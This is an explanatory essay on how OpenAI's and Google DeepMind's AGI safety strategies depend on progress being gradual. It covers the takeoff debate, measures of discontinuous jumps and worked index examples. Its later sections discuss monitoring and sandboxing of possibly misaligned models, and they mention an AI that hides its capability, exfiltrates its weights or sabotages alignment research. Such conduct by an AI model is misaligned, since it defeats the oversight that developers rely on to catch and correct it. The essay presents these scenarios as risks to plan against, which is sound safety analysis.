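# Sudden capability jumps and the safety strategies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

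## Background: two strategies that assume gradual progress

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, both intend to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at least as capable as skilled humans across most cognitive tasks. In the spring of 2025, each company published an account of how it hopes to do this safely. The accounts differ greatly in length and detail, but both assume that AI systems will improve in steps small enough that experience with today's systems stays useful for the next ones. If a new system were far more capable than expected from the earlier trend, the tests and safeguards developed for its predecessors might no longer work for it. Researchers call such a gain a discontinuous jump, and they had debated how likely one was for more than fifteen years before either company published its strategy.

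### The two documents

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* is a web page of about 3,000 words with no named author. It appeared in early March 2025, and on 7 March Nolan (2025) reported a former employee's objections to it in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. OpenAI describes the page as a "current snapshot" of the principles behind its thinking and says some of its beliefs may be wrong. Most of the text explains five principles: learning from real use as well as from theory, layering safeguards so that all of them would have to fail at once for harm to occur, preferring methods that improve as models improve, keeping humans in control, and sharing the work with the rest of the field. OpenAI refers readers to a separate document, its Preparedness Framework, for decisions about particular models. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's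 Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes a passage that differs slightly from the current wording, so OpenAI apparently edited the page after posting it.

Google DeepMind's document, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), is a 145-page research paper published on 2 April 2025. It has 30 authors, led by Rohin Shah and including the company's co-founder Shane Legg. They present it as a roadmap and a research agenda, with many problems still open. Four of them also wrote a short announcement for general readers, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), which offers the paper as a starting point for discussion with the rest of the industry. Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) described the paper as a call for long-term safety planning at a time when hype and competition were pushing companies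 to build faster.

The paper covers only severe harm, meaning incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity, which excludes a self-driving car crash. For most risks of a new technology, Shah and colleagues favour "observe and mitigate": release the technology in stages, watch what goes wrong, and tighten the safeguards. But waiting for the first case of severe harm is too dangerous, while early precautions rest on thin evidence, and some will prove useless or even counterproductive. Shah and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. They propose preparing now for dangers that could come from foreseeable capabilities and putting off the more remote ones until they are better understood. This works only if there is some warning before the remote dangers arrive, so the plan needs an assumption about how AI progresses.

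Google DeepMind sets out five assumptions in its safety strategy. It expects developers to keep building AI with broadly the current methods, and it sees no reason for capability to stop at the human level. It is unsure about timing but finds it plausible that powerful systems will exist by 2030, and equally plausible that AI that automates research will speed up further AI development. Finally, it assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not jump by large amounts while the inputs to them grow gradually. OpenAI contrasts a discontinuous world with a continuous one in the opening paragraphs of its own strategy, and bases its approach on the continuous one.

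### What the terms mean

The two companies do not define AGI in the same way. Shah and colleagues use Exceptional AGI as their concrete example, meaning a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. This is the fourth level on a scale from a 2023 paper by Morris and colleagues. The announcement by Dragan and colleagues describes AGI more loosely as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", which a system could achieve well before it reached the 99th percentile.

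OpenAI's page does not define AGI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, which relays reporting by The Information, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft requires an AGI to do better than people at most economically valuable work and to earn a profit of $100 billion or more. The profit condition makes sense in a contract but has little to do with safety. OpenAI now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On that view, the exact threshold for AGI matters little, so the missing definition is less of an oversight than it looks.

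Alignment is the work of making an AI system behave as people intend. OpenAI counts as misalignment any behaviour out of line with "relevant human values, instructions, goals, or intent". Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind limit the term to cases where the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. Suppose an AI running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. Shah and colleagues would class this as a mistake, a separate category that they set aside, but it could well count as misalignment under OpenAI's definition. Dragan and colleagues give an example that fits both definitions, in which a user asks an AI for cinema tickets and it hacks the ticketing system to get seats that other people already hold.

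Misuse stems from a human's bad intent. Google DeepMind defines it as a user deliberately instructing the system to cause harm that the developer does not want, for instance by attacking critical infrastructure. OpenAI defines it as any application of AI that violates laws and democratic values, including phishing, censorship and personalised propaganda.

The leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training means running the network over huge quantities of data and correcting the weights a little at a time, and training compute is the total amount of calculation involved. Scaling means increasing compute and data, and usually the size of the network, in the expectation of a more capable model. Researchers measure these increases in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Shah and colleagues attribute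 most of AI's long-run progress to growth in compute, growth in data and better algorithms, which produce more capability from the same compute and data. The inputs to AI progress are compute, data and the research effort, by people or AI systems, that produces better algorithms. Even if capability rises smoothly with these inputs, it can rise sharply in calendar time if the inputs start growing much faster.

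Capability is harder to measure than compute. Researchers usually measure capability with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. One well-known benchmark, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects. Scores on a benchmark of a single skill can rise suddenly without indicating much about other skills, so claims about general capability rely on broad benchmarks or on combined scores from many benchmarks.

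Iterative deployment is OpenAI's name for releasing successive AI systems and using what it learns from each to make the next one safe. OpenAI also sees releases as a way to give society time to adapt. It presents the practice as a break with its handling of GPT-2, a language model it held back in 2019 for fear of malicious use. Nolan reports that Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at the company, disputes that history. Brundage says OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and was therefore already deploying iteratively.

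### The dispute over takeoff

The idea that safety methods depend on whether AI progress is gradual or sudden is older than either company's strategy. It comes from a debate about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. The *AI Takeoff* entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of the debate took place, describes a "soft" takeoff as lasting years or decades. A "hard" or fast takeoff would be much shorter.

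In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), publicly debated how quickly AI would advance. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts the debate and what followed. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which many inventions built on one another over decades. Yudkowsky thought that human-like AI would become vastly superhuman within a few hours to a few years, depending on when one started counting.

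Yudkowsky's central argument in *Hard Takeoff* (2008) concerns AI that improves itself. If a bond's owner spends the interest, the returns add up in a straight line, y = mt, where t is time and m a constant rate. If the owner reinvests the interest, growth at each moment depends on what has already accumulated, dy/dt = my, and the total grows exponentially, y = e^(mt). An AI that rewrites its own algorithms is reinvesting in this sense. Yudkowsky expected this loop either to die down, because each improvement failed to produce further ones, or to accelerate out of control ("FOOM", in his shorthand). A smooth, moderate takeoff would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he considered unlikely. He also thought that computers were already much faster than anyone knew how to exploit for thinking, so the right discovery could put a lot of unused capacity to work at once.

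The equation cannot support all of that. As one commenter on the post objected, m can take any value, and the mathematics does not distinguish slow growth from fast. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could model the course of a takeoff quantitatively, and he made only qualitative predictions.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case for the other side in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. He made the testable prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, growing by a little under 3 per cent a year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, and a one-year doubling means 100 per cent. Christiano's "slow" takeoff is therefore extremely fast by historical standards, and is slow only in that it includes an intermediate stage. Before anyone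 can build a very powerful AI, he reasoned, someone will be able to build a somewhat worse one that is already valuable enough to change the economy. Similarly, AIs that are mediocre at improving themselves should precede ones that are great at it. He still gave a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three.

When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated in late 2021, Yudkowsky argued that some inventions, such as the nuclear bomb, have no useful weaker version. His favourite example was evolution. According to Astral Codex Ten's account, the step from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and the step from chimpanzee to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to science and spaceships. Christiano replied that evolution never selected for the ability to do science, whereas AI companies work directly on making their products useful and would not pass up an easy tenfold improvement.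 Christiano seems to have the better argument about chimpanzees, but it does not address Yudkowsky's other point that gradual progress may still look abrupt to people living through it, because regulation keeps weaker systems off the market or because a deceptive AI hides how capable it has become.

The label "slow" has caused confusion because continuous progress can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the one a millimetre away but the slope is very steep. The post discusses a forecast by Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with no break in the curve. OpenAI's page is ambiguous in the same way because it never defines "continuous", as a critic complained in MIRI's *A response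 to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*.

Whether takeoff would be gradual or sudden mattered to safety researchers because it affected what they should work on. Astral Codex Ten explains why. If takeoff is gradual, the danger becomes obvious before it becomes extreme. Researchers can test AI systems slightly below human level, governments have time to get involved, and nobody has to get every detail right in advance. The drawback is that many companies and states shape the outcome and no one is in charge. If takeoff is sudden, there is little warning, and the theory of how to align a superhuman system has to be complete before that system exists, with no chance of trial and error. Learning from each release is therefore a sensible plan if takeoff is gradual, but it comes too late if takeoff is sudden, and releasing increasingly capable models may only bring that takeoff closer.

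Later events have not settled the argument. In early 2022 Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at more than 16. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. A commenter under Christiano's post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* thought this came close to a win for Yudkowsky, though perhaps not on the exact terms. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives a reason for caution: the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. The bet was also about when AI would reach the standard, and a result can come earlier than a forecaster expected without coming suddenly.

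### Premises and trigger conditions

Neither document sets out a trigger condition as an explicit rule. A trigger condition is an observation that would, by the company's own reasoning, require a different strategy, and a company that builds its strategy on gradual progress might be expected to name one. Neither company writes that it will stop training, delay a release or switch to another plan if a model exceeds the trend by a given amount.

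Shah and colleagues accept that they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach if a new paradigm displaced the current way of building AI, but they don't specify how they would recognise such a shift or what would replace their plan. OpenAI expects to gather evidence that could lead it to update its approach, but doesn't specify what that evidence would be. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, went a little further in an earlier post, writing that "we would significantly change our plans" if the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing models shifted (quoted in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*). That condition concerns the effects of releases, regardless of how fast progress is.

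Both strategies therefore assume that progress will be continuous. If that assumption is false, the argument for each strategy loses its support, but neither document contains a commitment that would take effect as a result. The remaining questions for each company are what exactly it assumes, what would follow by its own reasoning if the assumption were false, and whether learning from one release to the next could still work.

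## What counts as a discontinuous jump

When people say that AI has made a sudden jump, they may mean any of four things. A company may have gained far more capability than usual from a given increase in compute, data or research effort. Capability may have risen in line with those inputs, but much faster than before because the inputs surged. A model may have become far better at one narrow task while its general ability improved at the normal rate. Or the public may have seen a jump that nobody inside the company saw, because the company never released the models in between.

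The difference matters because Shah and colleagues assume approximate continuity only for general capability relative to inputs, however fast progress is in calendar time.

### Measuring a jump in years

Researchers judge whether a jump in AI capability is discontinuous by how far a new model's score lies from the line through earlier models' scores. The mathematical definition of a discontinuity, a break in a function, is hard to apply to AI because models arrive one at a time, so a chart of their scores is a series of separate points.

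AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about the future of AI, turned that question into a measurement. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what one would expect by extrapolation. Its size is the number of years by which the progress came early. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, those 200 units would have taken 100 years. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. In general:

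size in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past rate − years elapsed

For a metric that grows exponentially, the same calculation is applied to its logarithm. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large. Because the formula subtracts the elapsed time, catching up to the trend does not count. If a metric stands still for a century and then makes all of that century's expected progress at once, the discontinuity is zero.

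Whether progress counts as a discontinuous jump depends heavily on the metric. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear sign that they made explosives more cost-effective. Anyone can find a jump by picking an odd enough metric, so AI Impacts excluded metrics that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. It also excluded metrics that start at zero. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* explains that the first unit of anything represents infinitely many years of progress at the previous rate. This second exclusion rules out many AI events that make headlines, such as the first time any model solves a certain kind of problem.

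The measurement also requires a past trend, and so at least two earlier data points. AI Impacts uses the average rate over the period its researchers judge to be the current trend. After one surprise they keep the old rate, but after two in a row they generally accept the faster rate as the new trend. Some data are so sparse or noisy that a new point was bound to miss any line through them. AI Impacts therefore calls a discontinuity "robust" only when it clearly departs from a well-established trend.

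Finally, whether a jump counts as discontinuous depends on the curve used to describe earlier progress. If one expects linear or exponential growth, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's biggest warships shows eleven discontinuities of ten to a hundred years between 1637 and 1876. None remains if one fits a hyperbola, which steepens faster than an exponential. The choice of curve also affects forecasts about AI. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a LessWrong post, notes that world output over the past 10,000 years fits a hyperbola. An economic explosion caused by AI would break with the steady growth of recent decades but could still fit that longer trend. One precaution is to try several scales, as AI Impacts did for AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that many people regard as a breakthrough in image recognition. AI Impacts found no ten-year discontinuity in the error rate, its logarithm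 or its inverse, though it had only two years of earlier results for comparison.

Ten years is a very high bar for a field that moves as fast as AI. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score so that researchers can compare models released at different times. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, a ten-year discontinuity would require a jump of at least 140 points. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024, and its o3 scored about 147 the following April. A new model could beat its predecessor by about 100 points, ten times the gap between o1-mini and o3, and AI Impacts would still not call the discontinuity substantial. Years of progress are a useful unit for AI, but these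 thresholds are far too high for judging whether a jump is dangerous.

### One index, four cases

Imagine an index of general capability that stands at 100 today and rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in training compute:

index = 100 + 10 × log₁₀(compute ÷ today's compute)

Compute has been growing tenfold every two years, so the index has been rising by 5 points a year. For simplicity, suppose that data and research effort always follow their usual trends.

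A company now opens an enormous data centre and increases its compute tenfold in two months. The index rises by 10 points, as the formula predicts, so there is no jump relative to inputs. Relative to calendar time, the company has made two years' progress in two months, a discontinuity of 22 months. The new model is only one ordinary step beyond the last, so much of what the company's safety researchers learned from the last one should still apply, but they lack the time to use it. Shah and colleagues expect a similar pattern if AI systems become expert AI researchers. They see a significant chance of a large jump relative to time, but they would not count it as a jump relative to inputs, because a surge in research effort would have caused it.

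In another version of the story, compute grows tenfold over the usual two years, but the index rises by 40 points instead of 10. The extra 30 points would have taken six years at the old rate, which matches AI Impacts' formula (40 ÷ 5 − 2 = 6). Gaining 40 points would normally have taken 10,000 times as much compute, but the company used only ten times as much. This is a jump relative to both inputs and time. The safety researchers have had their normal two years to prepare, but they prepared for a model 30 points weaker than the one they got.

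Capability can also jump relative to inputs without jumping relative to time. If a chip shortage held compute flat for two years and the index still rose by its usual 10 points, that would be a jump relative to compute, but a plot of scores against dates would show ordinary progress.

Now suppose that compute and the index are both on schedule, with a rise of 10 points, but the score on one particular test goes from 5 to 95 per cent. This need not mean that anything abrupt happened inside the model. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) builds a mathematics index with a formula in which the chance of a correct answer is

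P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. If every question's difficulty is midway between the abilities of the old and new models, and a is 0.59 per index point, the old model scores 5 per cent and the new one 95. With a at 0.1, the same 10-point difference in ability would raise the score only from 38 to 62 per cent. The jump on the steep test would also have looked smaller if the company had trained a model in between with about 3.2 times the old model's compute, which would have scored 50 per cent.

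A narrow jump can still matter, because a model that succeeds 95 per cent of the time is far more useful to a criminal than one that usually fails. Shah and colleagues worry less about a sudden gain in a single skill, because a complex harmful plan needs many skills and the model's weaker ones would limit it. That is reasonable for most tasks, but less so for AI research, since a model that suddenly became good at it could help improve all the other skills.

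For the last case, suppose the company trains a model every two years, each 10 points better than the one before. It withholds three and releases the fourth. Employees see four ordinary steps over eight years, while the public sees one jump of 40 points. AI Impacts' formula gives a discontinuity of zero, because the trend predicts a gain of 40 points over eight years, and outsiders who knew the trend could have predicted it. But schools, regulators and security teams would have had no practice with anything between the old model and the new one. OpenAI counts on steady releases to give society time to adapt, and society would lose that time if companies withheld intermediate models, even if progress in the laboratory were smooth.

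ChatGPT was built on technology nearly a year old, as Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* points out, but to many people its release in late 2022 seemed sudden. After GPT-4 came out in 2023, competitors began releasing models almost as soon as they had trained them, and large gains started to look small. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* attributes the impression of a slowdown to frequent releases, each a smaller step than the last generation's. The evaluation group METR tracks models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with 50% success. GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's, and GPT-4's was 36 times GPT-3's. Epoch AI finds both gains consistent with the long-run trend.

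Outsiders can fall behind again whenever companies hold models back. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how fast research was accelerating at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Globaia, METR's trend figure was higher than Anthropic's published figure, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased Anthropic models.

### Speed and surprise

Continuous progress can be fast. If the company with the new data centre repeated its tenfold increase every two months for a year, the invented index would rise by 60 points, or twelve years' progress at the old rate, while staying on the compute trend. A gradual takeoff might even take less time than a sudden one. Raemon's *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that in a gradual takeoff each generation of AI helps to build the next, whereas in a sudden one developers may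 not seriously apply AI to their own work until near the end. The gradual takeoff would be faster only if the early systems helped enough to make up for a slower start, and Raemon holds the view only weakly.

Shah and colleagues add in a footnote that a sufficiently drastic acceleration would count as a jump even if the curve had no break, provided the acceleration was relative to compute, data and research effort. A comment published with *Continuity assumptions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a mathematical version of this idea, Lipschitz continuity, which limits how steep a curve can be. On the invented index, the limit might be 15 or 20 points per tenfold increase in compute. Shah and colleagues give no such figure, so it is unclear how steep the curve would have to become before they gave up the assumption.

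A discontinuity can also be easy to foresee. AI Impacts measures departures from a trend, whether or not anyone expected them. The Burj Khalifa in Dubai was about 30 years ahead of the trend for freestanding structures when it became the tallest in 2009, but it had taken years to build in full view of the city. A company might likewise test a new training method on small models, predict the 40-point gain from the results and prepare for it before the large training run. The public would have no such warning unless the company shared its results. Progress that is on trend, meanwhile, will surprise people who have not been following it. Predictability helps only if people can use the time it gives them, and a predictable change may still be disastrous, as MIRI's critic of OpenAI observes.

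### Two hard cases

The first difficult case is a new training method with its own scaling trend. Shah and colleagues give the example of transformers, the network design behind today's language models, which follow a different scaling trend from the LSTM, an older design. They think another change of this kind is unlikely to produce a discontinuous improvement on existing models, but they do not rule it out.

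Whether a new method causes a jump can depend on when developers find it. Suppose the old method scores 100 + 10x points and a new one scores 95 + 20x, where x is the number of tenfold increases in compute from today. The new method is 5 points worse at today's compute, but the two are equal at 105 points, when compute has grown about 3.2 times. A company that has been testing both methods and switches at that point sees no jump, though its scores rise faster with compute from then on. But if nobody discovers the new method until compute has grown a hundredfold, switching raises the score from 120 to 135 at once. That 15-point gain equals three years' progress at the old rate. This is a small version of Yudkowsky's worry that the right discovery could suddenly make use of a lot of unused computing power.

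Reasoning models are a real example of a change in method. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, and the fourth measure showed no acceleration. On the ECI, reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and non-reasoning models by 6, so the gap between them grows by 8 points in a year, about 16 months' progress at the slower rate.

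That is a break relative to calendar time, but much less clearly one relative to inputs. In the same few months, developers began to use more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and more compute while the model was answering. Reasoning models look like a jump if one counts only the compute used in the original training, but some or all of the jump may disappear if one also counts the rest of the compute and the research that went into the method. Shah and colleagues name the inputs but do not explain how to add them up, so people could disagree about whether almost any new method counts as a jump.

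An inexpensive technique that improves a model already in use is harder still to classify. Suppose someone writes a program that helps a released model plan its work and check its answers, and the model's index score rises by 10 points overnight. The training compute has not changed, so the formula predicts no gain. The gain equals two years of progress, well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. Yet it could be more dangerous than a bigger jump in a model still in the laboratory. A company that discovers the technique can test the improved model before offering it to anyone. If an outsider discovers it and it works through ordinary online access, users everywhere can suddenly gain abilities that nobody has tested for safety, a situation Shah and colleagues call "potentially destabilizing". Many academic studies of scaling would miss such a gain because they keep the software around the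 model fixed to isolate the effect of scale.

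## Google DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity

Shah and colleagues define approximate continuity as the assumption that general AI capabilities will scale "fairly smoothly and predictably" with computation, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to these inputs. The assumption does not limit how fast capabilities can advance in calendar time. Samuel Albanie, one of the paper's core contributors, discussed its assumptions on AXRP (2025), a podcast about existential risk from AI, in an episode that covers continuity and acceleration as a single topic.

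Growing "smoothly" is different from growing "predictably". Suppose a small increase in compute always brings a small gain in capability, but the size of the gain drifts for reasons nobody understands. Capability would then grow smoothly, and a forecast one step ahead would be about right, but a forecast five steps ahead could be badly wrong. Google DeepMind needs smooth growth so that each model resembles the last, and predictable growth so that it can prepare for models several steps away.

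Shah and colleagues add in the paper's opening summary that the inputs must also increase fairly gradually. If a company multiplied its training compute a thousandfold at once, the new model might have little in common with the old one, even if capabilities rise smoothly with compute. The company has some control over this because it decides how much compute to use and can train intermediate models, but it has much less control over when its researchers will find a better algorithm.

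In footnote 9, Shah and colleagues count drastic acceleration relative to the inputs as a jump, explaining that its implications would be similar to those of a discontinuity. Suppose that the invented index, which rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, starts rising by 50 once it passes 120. The index speeds up, but there is no discontinuity. A company whose last model scored 120 now triples its compute, expecting to gain about 5 points, and gains about 24. Its safety researchers are no better off than they would be after a discontinuity, since they prepared for a much weaker model. The footnote makes the definition fit Google DeepMind's concern, which is whether preparations for the expected model still suit the one that arrives.

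### What Google DeepMind builds on the assumption

The most immediate benefit is that the company can find its mistakes by testing. Some mistaken beliefs about safety do no harm while models are weak. A company might believe that its reviewers can spot a misleading answer, and be right until the models argue better than the reviewers do. If capabilities grow in small steps, the first models to fool the reviewers will probably do so only occasionally, and the company can notice and correct the problem before the stakes are high.

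The safety plan therefore doesn't have to work for arbitrarily capable AI. Shah and colleagues plan for capabilities that could plausibly arise over the "next several scales" and leave more powerful ones for later. They do not say how much compute separates one scale from the next. In an interview excerpt quoted in a LessWrong post, *rohin shah on agi safety*, Shah says his team usually plans "somewhere between three months and five years" ahead. A number of scales corresponds to a fixed length of time only while inputs grow at a steady pace. If AI systems sped up research, several scales could pass in a few months.

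Shah and colleagues see advantages in deferring work on the more remote risks. Researchers can design a safeguard much more easily once they know how the dangerous capability works, and some worries will turn out to be unfounded. Besides continuity, the argument for waiting depends on safety research speeding up whenever capabilities research does, which the company itself has to ensure.

Goal drift is one of the risks that Shah and colleagues defer. A model that learned and reasoned intensively while in use might revise its concepts so much that it lost the goals instilled in training. In 2025 they judged that models' reasoning during use was far too weak for this, partly because current network designs sacrifice the ability to do long sequences of dependent calculations for faster training. They want researchers to keep measuring how well models learn new skills during use, to detect whether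 goal drift becomes plausible. They do not defer the related problem of a model that behaves well in training but then appears to pursue a different goal in unfamiliar situations.

Google DeepMind also defers the novel risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It can't name a capability to watch for these risks because it doesn't yet know which new capabilities such a system would have. It expects automated researchers to have replaced human ones before anyone builds superintelligence, and it would rely on what it calls bootstrapping, in which already aligned AI systems help align their successors. The plan covers recursive self-improvement by AI systems that do the same kinds of research as human engineers, but not by an AI that edits its own weights.

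Continuity makes foresight much easier, though Shah and colleagues point out that foresight is still necessary. Google DeepMind can extrapolate from trends instead of preparing for any capability at any moment. If models are steadily improving at hacking, the company can improve its detection of misuse before they become dangerous. If they are getting closer to being able to copy their own weights out of the company's computers, it can first strengthen the sandboxes, the isolated environments in which they run. But extrapolation works only if the company knows what its current models can do, and users often discover abilities that its staff missed.

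### What would still work after a jump

A large jump would weaken deferral most, because the company would suddenly face risks it had deliberately not studied. The jump would also weaken bootstrapping. An aligned model can help align a somewhat more capable successor, but there is less reason to trust its judgement of one far more capable than itself.

Amplified oversight, Google DeepMind's main answer to the problem of judging work that humans can't assess unaided, is better placed to cope with a jump in capabilities. In one version, two copies of a model show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. A more capable model is also a more capable critic, so the method improves along with the system it is meant to check. But the human judge does not improve, so a jump would leave the judge further behind. Shah and colleagues think an overseer could handle a moderately more capable system,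 even if the method would fail with a superintelligence.

Monitoring and access limits depend least on continuity. Google DeepMind plans to treat its models somewhat like employees who might be working against the company. A cheap automated system checks everything a model does and passes suspicious cases to more capable and expensive monitors. The model has access only to the tools it needs, and the company logs what the model does. These measures are meant to prevent severe harm even if training has failed and the model is misaligned. They don't require anyone to predict the model's capabilities exactly.

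They do depend on a monitor that can interpret the model's behaviour and a sandbox that can contain it. A monitor built around last year's model may miss what a far more capable one is doing, and sandboxes are among the defences that Shah and colleagues want to strengthen ahead of the trend. The company introduces special safeguards against misuse only after tests have identified a dangerous capability. Restricting a model to vetted users would work about as well after a jump as before, but the company has to discover the jump before it releases the model.

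A plan reduced to monitoring and access limits would also have a more modest aim. Shah and colleagues write that only their first line of defence, training an aligned model, makes bootstrapping possible. Monitoring and access limits can stop a misaligned model from causing a disaster, but they can't make it do its best to align the next model. It might even sabotage the work, and humans would struggle to verify novel research well enough to notice.

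Because powerful AI might arrive by 2030, Shah and colleagues favour safeguards that engineers can quickly add to the way companies already train and run models. These safeguards would also be the easiest to put in place after a sudden jump in capabilities, though that isn't why they favour them.

### Sudden gains that the plan can tolerate

Google DeepMind's strategy does not require capability gains to be perfectly predictable. Shah and colleagues consider sudden gains acceptable if they are not too large, too frequent or too general.

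A gain is too large if a model goes from completely incapable of a task to reliably capable of it in a single jump. Reliability matters because the harms Google DeepMind worries about most involve complex plans. Suppose a plan has ten steps that must all succeed, and the model succeeds at each with probability p. The whole plan then succeeds with probability p¹⁰. If p jumps from 5 to 50 per cent, the plan still works only about once in a thousand attempts, so the gain is tolerable. If p jumps from 5 to 95 per cent, the plan works about 60 per cent of the time, so the gain is too large.

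This protection is weaker when failed steps can be retried. If a model can recognise a failure and attempt each step up to three times, its chance of completing a step rises from 50 per cent to 87.5 per cent, and the ten-step plan works about a quarter of the time. Many attacks on computer systems allow such retries, but a plan that a single visible mistake would expose does not. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that even a moderately large jump carries some risk.

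Surprises need to be infrequent because a company can respond to one with a crash effort, but it can't work that way all the time. A team that needs three months to deal with each surprise can cope with one a year, but if there is one every two months, it falls another month behind each time.

Frequency in this sense depends on how fast inputs grow over time, which the assumption of continuity leaves out. Suppose there is one surprise for every tenfold increase in inputs. The team has plenty of time to recover if inputs grow tenfold every two years, but is overwhelmed if they grow tenfold every two months, even though capability is equally continuous with respect to inputs in both cases. Shah and colleagues expect to need AI systems for much of the safety work by the time progress is that fast, so that the capacity to respond grows too.

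A gain is too general if the model improves at every skill, because it then has no weak skills to limit what it can do. Sudden improvement in programming, planning and persuasion all at once would count as too general. A model could suddenly become excellent at finding software flaws without the gain being too general, if it still couldn't plan a long intrusion or cover its tracks.

The reasoning fits misalignment better than misuse. An AI acting on its own has to supply every skill a plan requires, whereas a criminal using an AI already has some of them. An experienced hacker might lack only the ability to find new software flaws quickly, in which case a narrow jump in the AI's ability to find them would be enough.

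Shah and colleagues list the conditions together, so a sudden gain apparently has to meet all of them. They give a rough size only for "too large", saying that a model would have to go from guessing to more than 90 per cent accuracy for the most concerning risks to take them by surprise. Their search of the research literature found a few jumps of that size on individual tasks, including a set of mathematical word problems. Under a strict reading of the conditions, those gains were intolerable, though nobody would call them dangerous. The conditions make more sense as a guide to judgement than as a pass-or-fail test.

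### What follows if the assumption is wrong

The extreme case is a single step from the chatbots of 2025 to an AI that makes all human economic activity obsolete. Shah and colleagues think such a leap would very likely bring some major problem they had not foreseen. They do not describe how Google DeepMind would respond.

They have more to say about milder failures. The less predictable the gains are, the wider the safety margins have to be. On the invented index, suppose that models become dangerous at 150 points and that each new model usually gains 10. The company wants to have its safeguards ready before it trains a model that might reach 150, so it sets an alarm level:

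alarm level = danger level − expected gain − largest likely error in the forecast

If forecasts are never off by more than 5 points, the alarm level is 135. Today's model scores 100, so the company has several model generations to prepare. If forecasts can be off by 30 points, the alarm level falls to 110, which the next model will probably reach. If they can be off by 45, it falls to 95, and the company should already have its full safeguards in place. Shah and colleagues conclude that if capabilities can't be predicted at all, adequate protection becomes economically infeasible.

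That conclusion assumes that the company will keep building more capable models, but it could stop instead. Shah and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper that not building AGI would prevent its harms, but they reject that option because it would also forgo the benefits. They don't say whether they would still reject it if adequate protection required more resources than the company could provide.

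Google DeepMind already uses such margins to decide which tests to run. Shah described this practice on the podcast 80,000 Hours, stressing that he spoke only for himself. The company designs its tests for dangerous capabilities to raise the alarm well before a model is dangerous. If the previous model scored below the alarm level, or the new one did so a month ago, the company can infer that the finished model is still safe without testing it again. Shah said the company's Frontier Safety Framework had allowed this since its first version. He sees little benefit in requiring every test before every launch, because researchers under tight launch schedules are pushed towards tests that are quick to run.

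That is a sensible use of scarce time if progress is continuous. But if capabilities jump, the company may learn of it late, because it relied on continuity when it decided not to test the new model. The margin protects against a gain somewhat larger than expected, but not against one larger than the margin itself, which is when a fresh test would matter most.

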